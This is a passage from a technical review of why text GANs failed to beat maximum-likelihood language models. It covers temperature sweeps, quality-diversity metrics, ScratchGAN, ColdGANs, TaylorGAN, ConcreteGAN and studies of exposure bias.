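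Tevet and colleagues acknowledged that this test always supplies a real prefix, so it doesn't measure exposure bias. A GAN could in principle score worse on this test and still write better text when continuing from its own words.

### The temperature sweep

Separate scores for quality and variety do not always show which model is better. On image captions, Zhu and colleagues found that LeakGAN had a higher BLEU-4 than maximum likelihood (0.355 compared with 0.305) but a much higher Self-BLEU-4 (0.848 compared with 0.583), which means its captions were less varied. This could mean either that LeakGAN learned to write better captions or that it only gave up variety for quality, as lowering the temperature does.

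Caccia et al. ran a temperature sweep, sampling from each model at a series of temperatures, measuring quality and variety at each one, and plotting the results as a curve. If a GAN has only learned to imitate the effect of lowering the temperature, its results will lie on the maximum-likelihood model's curve. A better GAN will have higher quality at the same variety. If the curves cross, the choice of model depends on how much variety the user wants.

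The team first tried the original GAN programs, but most were so prone to extreme mode collapse that the published results were hard to reproduce. So they built their own model, RL-GAN, which combined SeqGAN with improvements from later papers, including LeakGAN's shared features, MaskGAN's reward for each step and a learned reward baseline. They ran 300 trials, varying these features and other settings. The maximum-likelihood model used RL-GAN's code with adversarial training switched off, and had one-sixth as many trials.

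The artificial language gave the simplest demonstration that quality scores can mislead. The GAN scores below come from the papers that introduced the models.

| Model | NLL-oracle |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

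Lowering the temperature, without further training, gave a maximum-likelihood model a much better score than all four GANs. At a temperature of α = 0.4, it scored better than the 5.75 that Guo and colleagues had reported for real sequences. But at α = 0.001 it wrote the same sequence every time, so Caccia and Caccia did not count these scores as a win for maximum likelihood. They added NLL-test to measure variety and repeated the comparison over a range of temperatures with SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own RL-GAN. RL-GAN did better than the other two GANs, but maximum likelihood beat all three at every level of variety. Cooperative Training roughly matched maximum likelihood.

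They then turned to the EMNLP news sentences:

| Source of text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At a temperature of α = 0.8, maximum likelihood beat LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN had more variety than maximum likelihood at this setting, but results at other temperatures show that they were worse. At about 0.95, the maximum-likelihood model's BLEU was still level with that of the training data and far above the scores of these three GANs. Maximum likelihood also beat FM-GAN, whose creators had supplied their best model. When the team used LM and reverse LM scores instead of BLEU, maximum likelihood was again ahead over the whole range.

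On captions, LeakGAN and maximum likelihood had the same BLEU scores, to two decimal places, for sequences of two to five words. Maximum likelihood had more variety, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.38 compared with LeakGAN's 0.51. But LeakGAN's figure was uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues had reported 0.78 for it on captions, even though their figure for SeqGAN, 0.49, was the same as in Caccia and Caccia's table.

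Caccia and Caccia also considered whether temperature might distort the comparison. Temperature changes probabilities one token at a time, so lowering it doesn't always make the most probable sentences more common. Suppose a model starts 60% of its texts with "The", followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and the other 40% with "Yes", always followed by the same ending. The "Yes" text is the most probable, at 40%, since each "The" text has a probability of only 6%. Yet at a very low temperature the model always starts with "The", because it is the more likely first word.

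Two other methods avoid some of this distortion. One generates many sentences and keeps those whose probability under the model is above a threshold. The other, stochastic beam search, extends several candidate sentences at once and keeps the most probable. Both gave slightly better trade-offs between quality and variety than temperature, but the first became exponentially slower as the threshold rose, and the second could only adjust the trade-off in large steps. The model trained with maximum likelihood still beat RL-GAN when both used these methods.

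Researchers still use the sweep on newer kinds of text generator, where it can also reveal real improvements. Buzzard worked with diffusion language models, which gradually turn random noise into word embeddings. Forcing the embeddings onto the nearest words at every step raised BLEU-4 from 30.75 to 34.24, but it also reduced variety, raising Self-BLEU-4 from 59.54 to 81.76. Buzzard then restored variety by choosing randomly among nearby words, and varied the amount of randomness to trace a curve of quality against variety. At equal variety, the modified method gave better quality than the original.

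### A replication with other measures

*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) repeated the temperature sweep with the Texygen versions of SeqGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN instead of RL-GAN. The tests covered captions, news, film reviews and an artificial language. Maximum likelihood again did better than the GANs.

They also wanted a single number that would save researchers from drawing the whole curve. Their main proposal, MS-Jaccard, compares how often each word sequence $g$ occurs per sentence in real and generated text:

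$$\text{score}_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\{C_n(g, \text{real}),\, C_n(g, \text{generated})\}}{\sum_g \max\{C_n(g, \text{real}),\, C_n(g, \text{generated})\}}$$

The final score is the geometric mean of the scores for each sequence length. If a phrase occurs in one real sentence in ten but in three generated sentences in ten, it adds 0.1 to the top of the fraction and 0.3 to the bottom, so overusing the phrase lowers the score. BLEU would count every use as a success. On captions, RankGAN had a better BLEU-5 than maximum likelihood (0.376 compared with 0.334) but a lower MS-Jaccard score for sequences of up to five words (0.147 compared with 0.210).

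The artificial language showed the same pattern. SeqGAN scored better than maximum likelihood on NLL-oracle, summed here over whole sequences (163.2 against 167.0; lower is better). But it gave real sequences a lower probability than maximum likelihood did, and its Bhattacharyya distance from the oracle was 10.1, compared with 7.1 for maximum likelihood. This distance is symmetric between the two distributions, so it penalises missing text as well as bad text.

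The replication is weaker evidence about tuned models because Montahaei and colleagues kept Texygen's default settings. They also stopped training the GANs on real text when BLEU-4 was at its best. BLEU-4 doesn't measure variety, so this rule may have selected GANs whose output had already become less varied. They stopped training the maximum-likelihood model at its best likelihood, which does reward variety.

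### How strong is the evidence?

Bits per character and NLL-test favour maximum likelihood by design because they are versions of the objective it optimises. Likelihood also penalises mode collapse severely, as Montahaei and colleagues point out. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected a similar bias in the LM and reverse LM scores, because the judge is a language model trained by maximum likelihood. These concerns weaken Tevet and colleagues' result and part of Caccia and colleagues'.

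It can't explain the results with BLEU, Self-BLEU and MS-Jaccard, which only count word sequences. Those measures miss faults of meaning, but in Semeniuta and colleagues' study the language model also did better on the Fréchet distance, which is better at detecting such faults. A later GAN, ScratchGAN, did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a version of this distance. The main gap in the evidence is human judgement. Raters slightly preferred one SeqGAN at a single temperature, and Caccia and Caccia did not report human ratings, so we have no direct evidence of which model people would prefer at equal variety.

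The experiments were also small. Semeniuta and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs for nearly all their GANs. The EMNLP news collection has about 300,000 sentences of at most 50 tokens and a vocabulary of only 5,700 words. Caccia and Caccia considered it a test of long text, and argued that maximum likelihood should have struggled on it if exposure bias were a serious problem. But the risk of an error grows with length, so sentences this short are a mild test of exposure bias, and the results may not hold for documents of several paragraphs.

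The results also depend on which GANs were tested. RL-GAN represented a whole family of models, and Semeniuta and colleagues tested simplified versions of LeakGAN, without its manager and worker or its alternation between adversarial and maximum-likelihood training. RL-GAN did beat the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN on the artificial language, and it had six times as many trials as the maximum-likelihood model. But those trials had to cover many combinations of features. Caccia and Caccia list six optional features, so if each was either on or off, there were 64 combinations, with fewer than five trials for each to find suitable learning rates and other settings. They did not test RelGAN, which had only just appeared. Semeniuta and colleagues also acknowledged that they might have missed a well-behaved text GAN in their search.

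## What happened when the known training faults were repaired?

The comparisons of 2018 and 2019 did not settle whether text GANs lost because adversarial training is poorly suited to language or because nobody had trained them well. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind ran the strongest test of the second explanation. Their 2019 model, ScratchGAN, combined known remedies for sparse rewards, noisy gradients and overfitting, and used no maximum-likelihood pre-training. It trained reliably and came close to a maximum-likelihood model, but did not clearly beat it. Some later GAN papers reported small gains.

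### A reward for every token

ScratchGAN's generator and discriminator are both LSTMs. The discriminator reads a text one token at a time and, after each token, gives the probability $D(x_{1:t})$ that the prefix so far is real. The generator's reward for that token is

$$r_t = 2D(x_{1:t}) - 1$$

This reward runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the discriminator can't tell real text from generated text. Because the reward can be negative, a bad word can lose probability straight away, unlike in SeqGAN.

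Scoring prefixes also makes rewards less sparse. In the earlier example, where each token had an even chance of being acceptable, only about one 20-token text in a million was flawless. But in a batch of 512 such texts, about 256 would have an acceptable first token and about 128 would have an acceptable first two, so the discriminator could give some texts higher rewards than others from the start. Scoring prefixes also requires no rollouts, because one pass over a text produces all the rewards.

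As in MaskGAN, each token's return includes later rewards at a discount, $\gamma$:

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{s-t}\, r_s$$

Suppose the discriminator gives 0.5 to every prefix of "The minister said on Tuesday that the budget would purple" until the last word, where it gives 0.05. The reward is then 0 for every word except "purple", which gets −0.9. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.23$, the best setting on the EMNLP news sentences, "purple" has a return of −0.9, "would" −0.21 and "budget" −0.05. With $\gamma = 0.79$, the best setting on the larger WikiText-103 collection, "would" has −0.71 and even the first word, "The", has −0.11. At the lower value, later rewards count for little, so the generator learns mainly from whether its latest word kept the prefix realistic. Discounts across the whole range from 0 to 1 gave good results, so the choice was not critical.

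The generator's update also has the same form as MaskGAN's, but its reward baseline is much cruder than MaskGAN's critic. The baseline is the moving average described earlier, a single number for all texts and positions. Most of the noise reduction therefore had to come from large batches of 512 texts on the news data and 768 on WikiText-103. Averaging over 512 texts instead of 64 cuts the standard deviation of the gradient estimate by a factor of about 2.8.

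The team used dropout, a penalty on large weights and layer normalisation to stop the discriminator memorising its training data. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the discriminator's input, and layer normalisation keeps the network's internal values on a steady scale.

### Which repairs mattered

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured progress by the Fréchet distance between sentence embeddings, where lower is better. An early ScratchGAN generator, which wrote strings of unrelated words, scored 0.54. A SeqGAN-like model without pre-training reached 0.084, and the finished ScratchGAN reached 0.015.

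One ablation started from a SeqGAN-like model and added larger batches, discriminator regularisation, pretrained word vectors and a reward baseline, one after another. Larger batches helped most, and regularisation also helped substantially. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added. The starting model already had a reward for every token, so the ablation doesn't measure what those rewards contributed.

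*TaylorGAN* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect of batch size. Running the published ScratchGAN code on the news data gave an embedding distance of 0.0390 with batches of 64 and 0.0194 with batches of 512.

ScratchGAN was also stable, unlike most earlier text GANs. Fifty runs with different random seeds averaged 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and none diverged or collapsed. Varying the learning rates, network sizes and other settings over a wide range gave 0.021 ± 0.0056. A text generator can therefore train against a discriminator without mode collapse or instability, at least on single sentences.

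Several more elaborate ideas didn't improve results. Ensembles of generators and discriminators did no better than a single pair. Training against past versions of the opponent, a method also used in red-team training, didn't help either, nor did combining discriminators with different architectures in the hope that they would catch different faults. A discriminator that read in both directions could work but tended to overfit. The Wasserstein loss with straight-through gradients and the hand-made curriculum, both mentioned earlier, failed outright. Past opponents and ensembles are remedies for cycling and collapse, so they may have been mostly unnecessary once large batches had made training stable.

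### ScratchGAN against maximum likelihood

ScratchGAN did slightly better than the maximum-likelihood model on embedding distance for both datasets, and it kept a small lead on WikiText-103 in a temperature sweep. It did worse on the other measures. It beat earlier GANs in the sweep of BLEU against Self-BLEU but only narrowed the gap to maximum likelihood, and the language-model scores indicated that its text was less varied. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues concluded that ScratchGAN gives up some local consistency, such as grammar, for slightly better consistency across the sentence.

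The largest difference was in perplexity on real news sentences:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random | 5,725 |
| ScratchGAN | 154 |
| Maximum likelihood | 42 |

ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the maximum-likelihood model. Over a 20-word sentence, this means the maximum-likelihood model gives typical real text a probability about 190 billion times higher than ScratchGAN does. Maximum likelihood optimises perplexity, so the gap doesn't show that ScratchGAN's sentences are worse by the same margin. But they did have visible faults, such as a police officer who "would choose the honor of alcohol and reduce his defense and foundation".

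ScratchGAN did not get its results by copying the training data. Its samples shared fewer sequences of five or more words with that data than the maximum-likelihood model's samples did, and fewer even than unseen real sentences did. This low overlap is weak evidence of quality, though, because garbled text also has few long matches.

ScratchGAN's lead on embedding distance is doubtful. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues saved ScratchGAN every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best embedding distance, but they chose the maximum-likelihood model by its perplexity. Each model therefore had an advantage on the measure used to select it. The lead disappeared when others retrained both models on the news data. Lin, Wu and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0194 for both models against held-out sentences, and Kim, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous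 and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation*, measured 0.021 for both.

The maximum-likelihood model may also have been weaker than it needed to be. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had tuned its embedding size, LSTM size and dropout, and found that it needed a smaller network than the GAN to avoid overfitting. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper took this as a sign of poor regularisation and suspected that the model was "quite weak". The reviewer also asked for a version of ScratchGAN with pre-training, which would have tested the team's explanation that earlier GANs failed because pre-training kept them close to the maximum-likelihood solution. The meta-reviewer judged the paper important because many researchers had tried and failed to train a text GAN from scratch, but saw no convincing argument in it for abandoning maximum likelihood.

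### ColdGANs and cautious sampling

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, took nearly the opposite approach. They started from pretrained language models, trained them further by maximum likelihood, and then used the sparsest possible reward, 1 if the discriminator classified the whole text as human and 0 otherwise. They changed how the generator samples during training.

Their reason was that a discriminator is reliable only on the kind of generated text it was trained on. On a summarisation task, they trained one discriminator on human summaries and on summaries sampled at a temperature of α = 1. It gave α = 1 summaries an average probability of 0.23 of being human. But it gave 0.76 to summaries made by always choosing the most probable word, almost the same as the 0.79 it gave to human summaries. A discriminator trained on those most-probable summaries instead gave 0.84 to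 samples at α = 1. In practice people want text near the most probable output, which is where the usual discriminator, trained on α = 1 samples, gives the worst feedback.

ColdGANs therefore sample training texts from a more cautious distribution $\hat p$, for example the generator at α = 0.2, and train the discriminator on the same texts. Importance weights correct for the change:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat p}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\hat p(x)}\, R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

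In the earlier temperature example, cooling to α = 0.5 changed three token probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The weights are then 0.77, 1.53 and 4.6, so the rare third token appears less often but counts for more, and the average gradient stays the same. A text's weight is the product of its token weights. If every token had these probabilities, a typical 20-token sample would have a weight of about 0.16, and a few samples would have very large weights. In a given batch, the generator would mostly learn from likely text. Scialom and colleagues capped the weights at 5 and corrected for the cap with a second sample at the ordinary temperature.

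Their best version mixed low-temperature sampling with nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest set of tokens that holds most of the probability. They tested the method on generating unconditional news sentences, writing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and summarising news articles. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a human-written reference, but gives more weight to how much of the reference the output covers.

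| Network and training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 15.94 | 40.37 |
| T5-small, GAN at α = 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 | 36.42 |
| T5-small, ColdGAN at α = 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 | 40.74 |
| T5-small, ColdGAN with nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 16.86 | 40.61 |
| BART, maximum likelihood | 22.68 | 17.87 | 40.90 |
| BART, ColdGAN with nucleus sampling | 23.05 | 18.17 | 41.12 |

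The ordinary GAN made a good model worse, as in the earlier comparisons, but cautious sampling improved it. BLEU is harder to inflate here than in unconditional generation, because each output has its own reference and repeating one good sentence doesn't help. The gains also exceed the variation between runs, since the standard deviation in BLEU-4 was below 0.09 over ten runs with T5-small. But they are small, and they shrank with BART, which has 400 million parameters to T5-small's 60 million. The gain on questions fell from 0.90 to 0.37, and the gain in BLEU-4 on summaries fell from 0.92 to 0.30. Scialom and colleagues reused T5-small's best settings for BART, so tuning BART separately might have recovered some of the lost gain.

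Three professional English speakers rated the BART questions from 1 to 5. ColdGAN raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36, while relevance barely changed (4.43 to 4.45) and answerability fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01. Both models scored higher for fluency than the human-written questions, which averaged 3.66. Scialom and colleagues attributed this to people's informal language and grammar mistakes.

In a full temperature sweep on the news sentences, scored with BLEU and Self-BLEU, ColdGAN beat its own maximum-likelihood starting point along the whole curve. Its developers believed this was the first time a GAN had done so. This is the best evidence for a text GAN on this test, though BLEU can miss errors in meaning.

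Two further experiments concern exposure bias. The gain in BLEU-4 on questions grew with the length of the reference question, as expected if adversarial training reduced the build-up of errors. The team also trained one discriminator on text that the model had continued from its own words, and another on single words it had added to real prefixes. The first discriminator gained more accuracy as the texts got longer, but the second was also fairly accurate, so exposure bias can't be the model's only detectable fault.

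Replaying old samples to the discriminator made little difference. BLEU-4 on questions was 20.55 with replay and 20.52 without it. Training against past opponents also made little difference in ScratchGAN.

### TaylorGAN and ConcreteGAN

TaylorGAN, like ScratchGAN, trains from scratch, but with batches of only 64. REINFORCE ignores the discriminator's slope, and Lin, Wu and colleagues use it to estimate the rewards of sentences that the generator did not sample. If $y$ is the sampled sentence $x$ with the word at position $t$ replaced by $v$, the estimate is

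$$\tilde R(x \to y) = R(x) + (e_v - e_{x_t}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{x_t}} R(x)$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$. One backward pass gives an estimate for every possible one-word change. The estimates are reliable only for words with similar embeddings, so TaylorGAN gives less weight to distant ones. If it trusts no replacements, the method is REINFORCE, and if it trusts all of them equally, it is the straight-through estimator.

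TaylorGAN also limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change and rewards the generator for variety. With these additions in place, the team compared the estimators on the news data:

| Estimator | Embedding distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.0149 | 72 |
| REINFORCE | 0.0181 | 72 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.0218 | 6,369 |
| Straight-through | 0.0449 | 116 |

REINFORCE alone did far better here than in ScratchGAN with the same batch size (0.0390), so the new estimator accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The Gumbel-softmax generator had worse perplexity than uniform guessing over the 5,300-word vocabulary. Removing the reward for variety raised TaylorGAN's perplexity from 72 to 310, which suggests that the generator drops much of the data without that reward.

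TaylorGAN scored better than the maximum-likelihood model when compared with held-out sentences (0.0149 versus 0.0194, where lower is better), but the two were almost level when compared with training sentences (0.0105 and 0.0100). A separate language model assigned lower probability to TaylorGAN's text, which gave it a worse score (4.02 versus 3.43, where lower is again better). On BLEU across a range of temperatures, TaylorGAN approached the maximum-likelihood model but did not overtake it.

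Kim and colleagues' model, ConcreteGAN, combines an autoencoder with two GANs. The autoencoder learns to compress real sentences into vectors and reconstruct them. One GAN learns to produce similar vectors from noise, and the other uses policy gradient to train the decoder, which turns vectors into words. The model has no separate pre-training, but every training round includes a reconstruction step that raises the probability of real sentences, so it is still trained partly by maximum likelihood.

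On the news data, ConcreteGAN had a Fréchet distance of 0.019 and maximum likelihood 0.021, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Human raters gave ConcreteGAN's sentences 3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for both maximum likelihood and ScratchGAN. ConcreteGAN's BLEU-5 was much higher than maximum likelihood's (0.257 against 0.182), but it covered fewer of the word pairs in real text (0.806 against 0.842). Sampling from the maximum likelihood model at a lower temperature could produce much the same pattern, and Kim and colleagues did not report results across a range of temperatures.

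### Fairness and cost

The four projects differed in how much care went into the maximum-likelihood models they used for comparison.

| GAN | Maximum-likelihood model | Temperature sweep |
|---|---|---|
| ScratchGAN | Tuned, and chosen by perplexity | Yes |
| ColdGANs | Same pretrained network before adversarial training | News sentences only |
| TaylorGAN | Settings taken from ScratchGAN's comparison | Yes, for BLEU and language-model scores |
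| ConcreteGAN | Same structure as the GAN's decoder, no tuning reported | None reported |

When the comparison included both tuning and a sweep, the repaired GAN roughly matched maximum likelihood on one measure and did worse on others. ColdGANs show the strongest evidence of a real gain, but their adversarial training follows pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. The result therefore supports using a discriminator for a final improvement more than it supports replacing maximum likelihood.

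That improvement also took extra computation. One epoch of ColdGAN training on a single graphics processor took two hours with T5-small and five with BART. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) introduced a successor, SelfGAN. Its discriminator helps choose words during generation, and the generator is then trained on the resulting text by maximum likelihood. On news summaries, the most elaborate version of SelfGAN trained for 26 hours on four processors, compared with two hours for maximum likelihood, and the paper names the computation required as the main limitation.

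ColdGANs were less robust than their ten consistent runs suggest. In *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022), Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues, a team that included four of the five ColdGANs researchers, wrote that the method was still highly unstable when trained to convergence without a carefully designed learning-rate schedule. They traced this kind of instability to the reward, whose average rises as the generator improves, making the updates larger. If the average reward goes from 0.05 to 0.5, the same learning rate produces steps about ten times as large, even though the generator is by then close to the data and needs smaller ones. They therefore divided each update by the average reward.

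## Why did maximum likelihood win?

Maximum likelihood gets an exact target for every token from real text, whereas a text GAN has to estimate its training signal from its own samples and an imperfect discriminator. Exposure bias, which text GANs were meant to fix, also turned out to be small in the short texts researchers used. Much of the apparent improvement in GAN writing came from a narrower range of output, which a maximum-likelihood model can also produce if sampling favors its more probable tokens. The role of scale is less certain, because nobody seems to have trained a text GAN from scratch at the scale of a modern language model.

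### One gradient, two ways to compute it

As noted earlier, REINFORCE gives the maximum-likelihood gradient when the reward is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x)$. The derivation only multiplies and divides each term by $p_\theta(x)$:

$$\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

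Statisticians call this step importance sampling. It works as long as the generator gives some probability to every real text, as a softmax generator does. Che and colleagues built MaliGAN on this identity, using $D/(1-D)$ to estimate the ratio.

With this reward, even a perfect discriminator would only give the generator the gradient that maximum likelihood computes directly. A real discriminator gives a worse gradient because small errors in a high score become large errors in the reward. A score of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while 0.999 gives 999.

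Sampling adds noise even when the ratio is exact. Suppose each position in a text is an independent choice among three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in real text and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the generator. This generator is good, with a perplexity only about 5% above the lowest possible. By a common rule of thumb, $n$ weighted samples are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ real texts, where $w$ is the ratio. Here $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about 1.117 per token, or 9.1 for a 20-token text, so a batch of 512 samples is worth about 56 real texts. For a 100-token text, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about 62,000, so the generator would need that many samples to learn as much as it could from one real text.

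The noise comes mostly from good texts that the generator almost never writes. These are the texts it most needs to learn, and maximum likelihood trains on them directly.

Che and colleagues also proved that the discriminator need not be perfect. If every score lies between ½ and its ideal value, the update still reduces the distance to the data, given a large enough batch. The proof doesn't give the required batch size.

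The identity weakens one argument for adversarial training. A generator with this reward learns only from its own samples, yet its average update is the same as that of a model trained on real prefixes. Learning from its own samples therefore can't reduce exposure bias unless the reward also favours different texts. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the data to the distribution the model samples from, so training on real prefixes doesn't by itself bias the objective.

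Most text GANs used a different reward, such as $D$ or $\log D$, which pushes the generator toward minimizing a different divergence. The identity doesn't rule out that such a reward could produce better text. How much it could improve the text depends partly on how serious exposure bias was.

### How much damage did exposure bias do?

If exposure bias is serious, a model should continue real text much better than it continues its own. He et al. tested this with a 16-layer Transformer trained by maximum likelihood on half of WikiText-103. They gave it 20 real tokens, followed by 20 to 60 more that were either real or generated by the model, and had it write the next 20. They divided the score for continuations of real prefixes by the score for continuations of the model's own, so a ratio of 1.01 means that real prefixes improved the score by 1%.

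They also measured how far the model's next-word probabilities were from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so they used a large trained Transformer in place of real data and trained a smaller one on its samples. In a third test, human raters judged continuations from a model trained on the full collection.

| Measure | Ratio, 20-token prefix | Ratio, 60-token prefix |
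|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| Backward BLEU (coverage of real text) | 1.002 | 1.008 |
| Error in next-word probabilities (Jensen–Shannon) | 1.019 | 1.011 |
| Human rating of quality | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Human rating of consistency with the context | 1.038 | 1.033 |
| BLEU, real prefix against shuffled real prefix | 1.059 | 1.102 |

The model's scores dropped by between 0 and about 4% when it read its own text. Only on backward BLEU did the drop seem to grow with length, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Badly damaged prefixes did more harm. For example, replacing 30% of the tokens with random words lowered scores by about 10%. But when the model continued from a shuffled prefix, its later text was better than its first few words. He et al. called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops errors from building up.

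He and colleagues also tested two text GANs in the artificial setting. ScratchGAN predicted the next word better after prefixes it had generated than after real ones, so by this measure adversarial training had removed exposure bias. RankGAN still did slightly worse after its own prefixes, which they attributed to its maximum-likelihood pre-training. Since ScratchGAN did not clearly beat maximum likelihood, exposure bias can't have been the main problem limiting maximum likelihood's performance on short texts.

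He et al. acknowledged that their measures were only proxies. For instance, a model that ignores all previous words has no exposure bias but writes nonsense. They also used prefixes of at most about 100 tokens.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, studied longer texts and reached the opposite conclusion. They adapted a result from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token after real prefixes, measured as the KL divergence from an oracle's next-token probabilities. The total error over a text of $T$ tokens that the model writes itself then satisfies

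$$T\epsilon \;\le\; \text{total error} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

The lower limit applies if errors never accumulate. Arora and colleagues reported the percentage by which the total exceeded this limit. They tested the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) on 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each, letting it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. The oracle was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia collection.

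| How the model chose tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, five candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling at α = 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at α = 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

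The excess grew almost in proportion to length, which is good evidence that errors accumulate. Perplexity barely reflected this accumulation. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error after real prefixes, but at only 0.40 with the error per token in the model's own text.

Arora and colleagues described the growth in total error as near-quadratic, but the effect is modest. In theory, the total error for a 500-token text could be anywhere from 1 to 500 times the lower limit, and a 39% excess is 1.39 times that limit. The oracle was itself a language model trained by maximum likelihood, so its predictions after a garbled prefix may not match how a person would continue.

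They also argued that accumulated error causes bad text, because the decoding method changes the quality of the text without changing $\epsilon$. But greedy decoding could repeat itself simply because it always takes the top token, so comparing decoding methods doesn't isolate exposure bias.

The two studies' results for ordinary sampling still differ, with one finding a loss of a few percent and the other 39%. Three differences between the studies may explain this, but no experiment has separated their effects. Arora and colleagues used texts that were several times longer. They also measured the loss with KL divergence, which has no upper limit and can be dominated by a few very bad predictions, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence used in the other study is bounded. Finally, their model hadn't been fine-tuned on the collection that the oracle represented.

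Text GANs mostly generated sentences of at most 50 tokens, and He and colleagues' results suggest that correcting exposure bias would improve text of that length only slightly. Correcting it could improve longer texts more, but estimating a gradient from samples is also hardest for those texts.

### Did adversarial training mainly narrow the output?

Caccia and colleagues tracked their generator's entropy, or how varied its output is, throughout training. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the model assigned much lower probability to real text. Their best GANs had a lot of pre-training and the smallest learning rates, so these models had moved least from the maximum-likelihood solution. Semeniuta and colleagues had also found that low learning rates worked better.

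Maximum likelihood may spread probability too widely, so an adversarially trained generator's lower entropy isn't necessarily a fault. But in the temperature sweeps, lowering the maximum-likelihood model's sampling temperature gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than adversarial training did. Caccia et al. left open whether adversarial training changed the model's distribution in any other useful way.

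Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a mechanism for the drop. Policy-gradient training mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and any positive reward makes a sampled token even more likely. They called this the peakiness effect, and it can occur even if every token earns the same reward.

For example, a generator might choose among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a constant reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1. The average change to each logit is zero. But 60% of the time the generator samples the first token, and that token's probability rises to 0.74. Averaged over the three possible updates, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.81 nats. The learning rate is large so that the effect is visible in one step.

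Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. They gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens a reward of 1, and all others 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In real translations, the correct token was outside the model's top three choices about half the time.

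Training a full translation model with BLEU as the reward lowered average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82 and raised the BLEU score on test data from 30.31 to 30.73. A constant reward of 1, which contains no information about the translations, raised the score to 30.72.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed this result in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained translation models on transcribed talks, starting from models already trained either on this kind of text or on other text.

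| Training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with a reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training (compares five sampled translations) | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Maximum likelihood on reference translations | – | 29.38 |

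On the new kind of text, the constant reward sharpened the model's probabilities more than any other method without improving BLEU. A lower learning rate gave an average gain of only 0.09. An informative reward raised BLEU by several points, so sharper probabilities can't explain all the gains from policy gradients. On familiar text, the model had little left to learn and the gains were small. Kiegeland and Kreutzer thought this might explain why a constant reward had done so well in the earlier study.

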